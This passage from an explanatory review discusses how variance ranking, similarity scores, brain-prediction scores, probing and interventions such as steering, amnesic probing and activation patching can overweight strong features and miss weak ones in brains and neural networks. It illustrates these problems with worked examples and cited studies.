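Brains also have strong signals that need not reflect the computation under study. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, filmed animals performing a well-learned task while imaging their brain activity. Movements dominated activity across the cortex, especially movements that the task did not require. Ranking signals by variance would have placed those related to these movements above those related to the animal's decision.

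Averaging over repetitions removes movements unrelated to the stimulus, but not those that the stimulus reliably causes, such as a startle or a change in posture before a particular choice. Researchers can measure these movements and include them in the regression. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* used this approach to test whether neural signals about past trials were really signals about posture. The regression included the animal's choices, their outcomes, the history of trials and visual events, together with its body position, head angle and a summary of the video. It explained an average of 32.8% of the variance on held-out trials, and more than 85% for some neurons. Movement and posture could not fully account for the signals about past trials.

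Sensory areas also devote unequal numbers of neurons to different features. Bakhtiari (2024) cites horizontal and vertical orientations, and the expanding patterns of motion an animal sees when it moves forward. In a simulated population with 70% of its neurons tuned to one orientation, the table of distances between stimuli was visibly distorted compared with an evenly tuned population's. A network with the same features as the brain could therefore match it poorly if the proportions differ.

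In this case, though, the strength of a feature's signal affects behaviour. When Bakhtiari and colleagues showed people noisy patterns of motion, the participants tended to report contraction, although the brain has more neurons for expansion. The proposed reason is that people rely mainly on the expansion neurons and interpret a weak response from them as contraction. Bakhtiari and colleagues reproduced the bias in a classifier trained on an easy and a hard feature. Later stages of processing may rely more heavily on the stronger signal, so not every imbalance in the brain should be treated as a measurement artefact.

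### Which neurons end up in the recording

A recording usually covers a small and uneven sample of a region's neurons. It is more likely to miss hard features if they are concentrated in fewer neurons, as they were in the networks trained on parity. Suppose 60 of 100 neurons carry e and only two carry h, and a researcher records ten at random. The recording has about a 0.005% chance of missing e entirely and an 81% chance of missing h.

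Choosing which voxels or neurons to analyze can add to this. Researchers often discard voxels that respond inconsistently, and a voxel in which h has a third of the amplitude of e needs nine times as many repetitions to be equally reliable. Tuckute and colleagues kept only voxels above a signal-to-noise threshold, but two components remained the best number when they repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with none. Lampinen and colleagues add that if neurons carrying a hard feature respond more to an easy one, as in the parity networks, an analyst might group them with the easy-feature neurons or exclude them for responding to a mixture of features.

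Similarity scores are a poor way to detect a biased sample. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) compared small groups of neurons with the whole population in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. About 5% of the neurons, even when chosen at random, were enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum.

This suggests that a small recording gives nearly the same score as a complete one, so the score provides very little information about the other 95%. When Bertram and colleagues chose clusters of neurons with similar responses instead of a spread-out sample, RSA and CKA remained high, but in one set of recordings from visual cortex, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier of stimuli fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

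They also trained digit classifiers with an extra objective that pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and the CKA with ordinary classifiers was 0.976, the same as between two ordinary classifiers. Yet the specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% compared with 31.8%) and relied on more separate groups of units for each digit. The difference in accuracy is small, but it shows that networks with indistinguishable CKA scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

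### Simple variables in the scores of language models

Language models predict brain activity during reading and listening, but part of their success has little to do with language. Sentence length, a sentence's position in a passage, and the number of words spoken per second can all affect brain responses, for example through effort or fatigue. These features are also easy to decode from a transformer, which represents the position of every token.

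Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, notes that surface properties of this kind add predictive power, and that an untrained transformer already provides positional information and a large number of random features for the regression to use. To measure how much training adds, Parra trained 25 small GPT-2 models. Five learned from simple English stories and the other twenty from computer code in four forms. Three more models kept their random starting weights. These are the average correlations with brain activity over all layers:

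| Brain data | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI, sentences in passages | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Functional MRI, 1,000 sentences, averaged over five people | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Functional MRI, stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In the second row, an untrained network scores 84% as high as one trained on English. In the last row, training on English does not raise the score. The code models score about the same as networks with random weights, so their scores don't show that training on code makes a network more brain-like.

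The English models were clearly better than the code models on the first two datasets. All five also beat all three untrained models there, but with so few untrained models, this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Even the gain from English may depend little on sentence structure. Parra also trained models on stories with shuffled word order, and their scores on the passages were only 0.004 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing every content word with an invented one did not lower the scores. With only three models of each type, the experiment could have missed a small effect. But if a network trained on scrambled sentences scores almost as well, the score is a weak test of whether a network processes sentences as people do.

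Another result suggests that a few dominant directions don't explain everything. Parra compared the models with the passage data using RSA, which doesn't fit a regression. English models reached a correlation of 0.14, about twice that of the others, and their correlation was still higher after Parra removed the leading principal components.

### Controls for simple variables and adjacent recordings

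The most direct control is to include the simple variables as nuisance regressors, which are predictors added only so that the variance they explain is not attributed to the network. The researcher fits one model with the nuisance variables alone and another that adds the network, then reports the difference in variance explained. Suppose a voxel's response has a variance of 10, of which sentence length accounts for 4, meaning for 1 and noise for 5. A network that represents both length and meaning explains 50% of the variance. Length alone explains 40%, so the network adds only 10 percentage points.

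This control can remove too much. Long sentences tend to be harder to understand, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the response to difficulty. Like partial RSA, the control works only for variables that the researcher has measured.

Comparisons that use functional MRI need a separate control for timing. The signal changes over several seconds, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other whatever the person is hearing. Suppose successive measurements have a correlation of 0.8, which fades with distance. If a researcher assigns time points to the test set at random, many will have training points on both sides, and averaging those two neighbours predicts the missing value with a correlation of 0.88, without any information about language. A network whose activity also changes slowly can predict the signal in the same way, by indicating when each measurement was taken.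 If the nearest training point is 30 measurements away, its correlation with the test point is only about 0.001.

The solution is to hold out long stretches of data. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories, and held out six or seven whole stories at a time. Parra also kept each passage or story entirely in either the training set or the test set, but split the 1,000 sentences at random.

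### Variance partitioning and variance-matched features

Guo and colleagues wanted to know which features of a language model account for its brain score. They decomposed the activity of GPT-2 XL with sparse autoencoders and used GPT-4 to label the dictionary elements by type, and two people checked a sample of the labels. Some elements responded to meaning, others to syntax, individual words or how predictable the next word was.

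They then used variance partitioning. The unique contribution of a set S of elements is the variance that the full model loses without it:

$$\Delta R^2_{\text{unique}}(S) = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{full without }S}$$

At layer 24, the full model explained 9.2% of the variance in the recordings. Semantic elements alone explained 8.1%, or 88% of the total, but their unique contribution was 4.8%, or 52% of the total. Other elements could also predict the remaining 3.3%. The importance of semantic elements is therefore between 52% and 88%, depending on how the shared variance is assigned. Their Shapley value, which averages over combinations of element types, is 65%. Syntactic elements uniquely contributed 12% of the total, and elements for individual words made no unique contribution.

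Variance partitioning doesn't correct for feature strength. Semantic elements made up 41% of the dictionary and might predict the brain well simply because there are many of them or because they are very active. Guo and colleagues therefore compared them with random sets of elements:

| Elements used to predict the brain | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.304 |
| Semantic | 0.285 |
| Random, with the same total variance | 0.213 |
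| Random, with the same number of elements | 0.198 |
| All except semantic | 0.189 |

The gap between 0.285 and 0.213 is good evidence that semantic elements have an advantage beyond their strength. But the baseline is also high. The matched random elements explain a little over half as much variance as the semantic ones, so reporting only the 0.285 would be misleading.

Matching the total variance is an incomplete control even for the network. Two sets of elements may have the same total, but if one has a few strong elements and the other has many weak ones, ridge regression will favour the first. The control also does nothing about differences in variance within the brain recording. If meaning causes most of that variance because stories keep changing topic, semantic elements will score well even if the brain depends just as much on syntax.

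The location of the effects provides a further check. Before looking at their results, Guo and colleagues used earlier brain studies to predict where five kinds of meaning, such as emotional or spatial content, would have their strongest effects. They chose 10 of 25 combinations of meaning and brain region. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the ten they had chosen, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A single strong feature present everywhere in the brain would not produce this pattern. However, the result concerns kinds of meaning, so it doesn't address whether syntax is underestimated.

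### The evidence from training

The main defence of brain scores is that networks trained on a task generally predict brain recordings better than untrained ones. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose with the amount of training on all eight sets of recordings, which came from electrodes, functional MRI, EEG and MEG. A quirk of one recording method is unlikely to explain a result that holds across all four. The amount of training data mattered more than the size of the network.

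*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) compared nine trained networks with untrained versions of the same architectures, using the responses of human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, to 62 images of objects. After training and fitting, all nine networks predicted the geometry of the region's responses well. Fitting meant reweighting the networks' principal components to match the brain data. So the defence holds for vision, but good performance depended on the fitting as well as on what the networks had learned.

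Gokce and colleagues trained a vision network on neural recordings along with its usual task. Its scores rose moderately and, for most of the recordings, kept rising with more data. The improvement carried over to other datasets and types of recording. The plateau reached through ordinary training therefore isn't the limit of what a network could predict.

A gain from training still doesn't show which features produced it, and the network may not have learned any new ones. Suppose an untrained network already carries e with a variance of 1, and training raises this to 9, as happened to the easy feature in the parity experiment, which training amplified. With a penalty of α = 9, ridge regression recovers 10% of e before training and 50% afterwards. In a voxel that also contains noise or other features, the cross-validated score can rise because e has become easier to fit, even if the network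 has learned nothing about h. Comparing the gain under weak and strong penalties, with enough data to fit both regressions, would help to distinguish amplified features from new ones.

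## Testing importance by intervention

Probes, similarity scores and brain scores all measure activity without changing it. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the activity that carries the feature and see what happens to the output.

### Adding, removing and replacing activity

Steering adds a vector to the activity, usually a difference vector, which is the average activity when a feature is present minus the average when it is absent. In the running example, the difference vector is 6u for e and 2v for h. Subtracting 6u from a state with e = +1 moves its component along u from 3 to −3, where the inputs with e = −1 lie. The readout uses only the sign, so a push only has to exceed 3 for e or 1 for h to change the label.

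Removal deletes the component of the representation along the feature's direction, or along several directions if the feature occupies more than one. In the running example, removal reduced the report of each erased feature to chance.

Replacement, often called activation patching, copies in part of the activity from a run on another input. If the component along v comes from an input with h = −1, the network should output −1 for h, and its output for e should not change. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses optimisation to find which directions to swap.

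Lampinen and colleagues steered one of their multilayer perceptrons that report an easy and a hard feature. They added multiples of each feature's difference vector to the network's activity for every test input. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy label for every input and changed no hard labels. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, although pushes far larger than needed to flip the hard labels also changed some easy labels.

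The network therefore uses both features, but the size of the push doesn't measure their importance. One unit of movement changes the output for h three times as much as the output for e, so ranking features by effect per unit would put h first. However, each label flips when the push equals half of that feature's own difference vector.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the linguistic properties that probes can decode from it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

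These results are for the last layer, in the version of the test where the input includes the word BERT has to predict. BERT's accuracy was 94% before anything was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
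| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the effect of removal. The clearest example is phrase boundaries, which probes decoded well but which could be removed without harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers.

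The correlation itself is weaker evidence because it covers only six properties and the probe accuracies are hard to compare. Guessing gives 86% for named entities and 11% for dependencies. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77.

The number of directions removed also varied widely between properties. This version of BERT has 768 numbers per token, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties with gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activity for all the other labels to the average for that label. LEACE removes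 all linearly decodable information about a property while changing the activity as little as possible.

Removing dependencies with the original method lowered word accuracy by 85 points, and random removal lowered it even more. Mean projection lowered it by 15 points and LEACE by 7, while matching random removals lowered it by less than one. With these two methods, removing fine-grained parts of speech had the largest effect, at 29 and 23 points respectively. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct dependency labels back and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered to 97% after mean projection but only 87% after the original method, which suggests that the original method had removed a lot of other information. The measured importance of a property can therefore depend heavily on the removal method.

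### Driving a network with brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used replacement to compare a network with brains. They argue that the variance a brain region shares with a network layer may have little to do with the task. If the two really correspond, the region's activity should be able to replace the layer's.

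Researchers fitted a linear map from brain recordings to a layer of the image classifier VGG-16. For new images, they replaced the layer's activity with the map's output for the brain recordings and let the remaining layers produce an answer. They did this with two sets of human functional MRI recordings and one set of electrode recordings from macaques.

Analyses of shared variance usually match early visual areas with early network layers and late areas with late layers, and Sexton and Love found the same pattern when they analysed the macaque recordings this way. When they instead replaced a layer's activity with values derived from the recordings, every region drove the network best through the later layers, even primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process an image.

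They suggest that later areas send information about the object's category back to earlier ones. Most of the variance in an early area would still reflect simple properties of the image, while a weaker signal would carry the category. The timing in the macaque data fits this explanation. Overall firing in V4, the earlier area, initially predicted firing in inferotemporal cortex, but for activity that could drive the network's answer, the influence initially ran from inferotemporal cortex to V4.

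Early layers might do badly simply because later processing magnifies errors in the translation. Sexton and Love found that VGG-16 tends to reduce added noise instead of amplifying it, which makes this less likely. But a signal that VGG-16 can use isn't necessarily one that the brain uses. Lampinen and colleagues add that the network could lack weak features that are essential to the brain. Finding out which features the brain uses would require intervening on it, which is usually infeasible.

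### How researchers choose what to test

An intervention can only test a candidate feature that someone has already picked out. Lampinen and colleagues point out that candidates usually come from regression, principal component analysis or clustering, all of which favour strong features. A study could confirm that all its candidates affect the output and still miss h.

Choosing elements of a sparse autoencoder by when they are active has a related weakness. Hoang and colleagues note that this method can miss elements that would change the output in the desired way. They also found that elements involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects on the output, as expected when the right answer changes with every prompt. Averaging those effects over prompts could make an important element look unimportant.

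Even when a researcher has chosen a weak feature, a strong one can end up in the intervention. Suppose e and h agree on 90% of the inputs used to compute the difference vector for h. The average component along u is then 2.4 when h = +1 and −2.4 when h = −1, so the vector is

$$4.8\,u + 2\,v$$

Subtracting it from the state with e = h = +1 moves the components from 3 and 1 to −1.8 and −1. Both labels flip, although the researcher meant to change only h. Someone who checked only the report of h would count this as a success. Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem by making their features independent.

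### Redundant and hidden causes

If two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing only one of them doesn't prevent it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would not identify either as a cause.

The network with nine copies of the h unit behaves the same way. Its readout adds the copies, each with a weight of 1/9, so removing eight of them still leaves h/9, which has the right sign. A researcher who removed units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered to the reported label.

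In a related case, called preemption, one cause prevents another from acting. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have hit it if Suzy had missed. Similarly, some attention heads in language models are backups that take over when a researcher disables the main ones. Testing components one at a time finds the main head, but it finds the backup only if the researcher has already disabled the main head. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies across inputs.

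Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contribution of others. Suppose a network adds three independent features, each +1 or −1, and answers with the sign of the sum. Changing the first from +1 to −1 changes the answer only when the other two disagree, which is half the time. Changing it to −3 makes the answer −1 whatever the others are. The larger change makes the first feature look like the sole cause, even though the network normally relies on all three equally.

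Mueller recommends removing a component when it is active and also activating it when it is not. In the network with nine copies, raising a single copy far enough would flip the label, so this test would find the effect that removal had missed. However, an injection that is too large causes the problem in the majority example. Testing every combination of components would be more thorough, but there are far too many. Mueller also acknowledges that causes in neural networks usually add up, so removing one has at least some measurable effect. He adds that nobody had yet shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in large language models.

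### Activity outside its normal range

Interventions can put a network into states that no input produces. In the running example, removing h sets its component to 0, but that component is always +1 or −1 for real inputs. Pushing the activity by 3.1 along u moves e to −0.1, which flips the label but matches neither of the values e takes for real inputs.

Swapping the component along v between inputs is safe here because every combination of e and h occurs, but most distributions aren't shaped this way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some swap of coordinates will produce an unnatural state unless the natural states fill a box aligned with those coordinates. If they fill a disc of radius r, for example, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies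 outside the disc. They also found that mean-difference steering, sparse-autoencoder reconstruction and DAS all shifted activity away from its natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless to many conclusions if later layers ignore it. It is more serious if it activates a part of the network that real inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four inputs to a layer, x₁ to x₄, and a hidden unit that computes

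$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network outputs "class A" if the activations of its hidden units sum to a positive number. One of these units is inactive for the natural examples of both classes, which the network separates with two other units. The class B example (0, 0, 1, 0) activates none of the three. Adding the difference vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first unit now has an activation of 0.5, the other two remain at zero, and the output changes to A. The intervention therefore gives the expected result through a unit that the network never uses for natural inputs.

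Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built this situation into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They planted extra pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt, then switched them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between the altered activity and its nearest natural neighbour was a poor indicator of which successes were misleading. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", it identified them less well than chance in every model.

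Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron in those layers back into its normal range for the answer given and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway had pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

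Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially likely to find such routes. In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Without planted pathways, the problem affected at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes in one test of subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on out-of-range activity, but Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions that normally carry the answer. The check can miss routes that keep every neuron in range, so the low figures don't rule out the problem.

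Feature strength also complicates distance checks. In the running example, a state with e halfway between its two values is 3 away from the nearest natural state. A state with h at three times its normal size is only 2 away, so it would appear less unusual in a distance check.

For features with many ordered values, the path of the intervention also matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between days of the week, which its activity arranges in a loop. Steering in a straight line cut across the loop and made the model's answers jump between non-adjacent days, while steering along the loop took the answers through the days in order. This is good evidence that some odd effects of steering come from leaving the natural range of activity. However, Wurgaft and colleagues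 fitted the loop after reducing the activity to its 64 leading principal components, so their method could miss structure in weaker directions.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering. The theorem doesn't establish how much this matters, because prompts can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and even a tiny, harmless change would almost surely miss them all. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the more practical assumption that stronger steering moves activations further from their natural range and makes the output less reliable.

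Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to keep altered activity close to natural activity that has the intended feature values. In a language model, this reduced the shift away from natural activity without making the interventions less accurate. They stress that the training lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

### The dispute over the word "bias"

One objection to calling the easy feature's greater strength a bias is that easy and hard features differ in computation. Another is that strength has consequences. For example, a disturbance of size 2 in the wrong direction changes the report of the hard feature, h, but not of the easy feature, e.

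The strength of a feature's representation also affects what a later system learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on their networks' representations. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the label well, but not when both were weak predictors.

The running example suggests why. If each feature matches the label 60% of the time, the ideal classifier has each contribute ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the log-odds. At 99%, the ideal contribution is 4.6. Gradient descent starting from zero increases the contribution of e nine times as fast as that of h, because e has nine times the variance. Both features soon reach the small contributions needed at 60%, but at 99% e removes most of the errors early on, which leaves little pressure to learn h. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that later layers of a network may favour strong features for similar reasons,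 which would reinforce the preference for simple features.

Lampinen and colleagues sympathise with the objection, but reply that common analyses lead researchers to biased conclusions about the system, whatever one calls the representation itself. This seems right when researchers want to know which features the output depends on. If they want to predict which feature will survive noise, or which one a new classifier will learn first, how strongly each feature is represented also matters.

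Defining "computational role" involves a similar choice. Lampinen and colleagues accept that one could count a feature's complexity as part of its role, in which case the easy and hard features would no longer have equal roles. They argue that this definition would change the terminology but not the results.

### Starting from behaviour

Lampinen and colleagues propose describing what the system does as completely as possible, then looking for the activity that mediates each part of that description. In the running example, the system reports e and reports h. Removing u destroys its ability to report e but leaves its ability to report h intact, so something else must carry h, even though u accounts for 90% of the variance. Searching for changes in activity that flip the report of h would then lead to v.

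This approach would also have given low priority to GPT-2's highest-variance direction, which has almost no effect on the output. It doesn't remove the other problems with interventions, since a backup mechanism can still go undetected and a search can still find an unnatural route. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing behaviour in a wide range of settings, with systematic changes that may engage different mechanisms.

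The hardest part is describing what the network does. A network with two outputs has a short list of behaviours, but nobody can list everything that a person or a large language model does. Common behaviours are the easiest to notice. If a feature is necessary for only one prompt in 100,000, the behaviour that depends on it may be left off the list, and then nobody will look for the feature.
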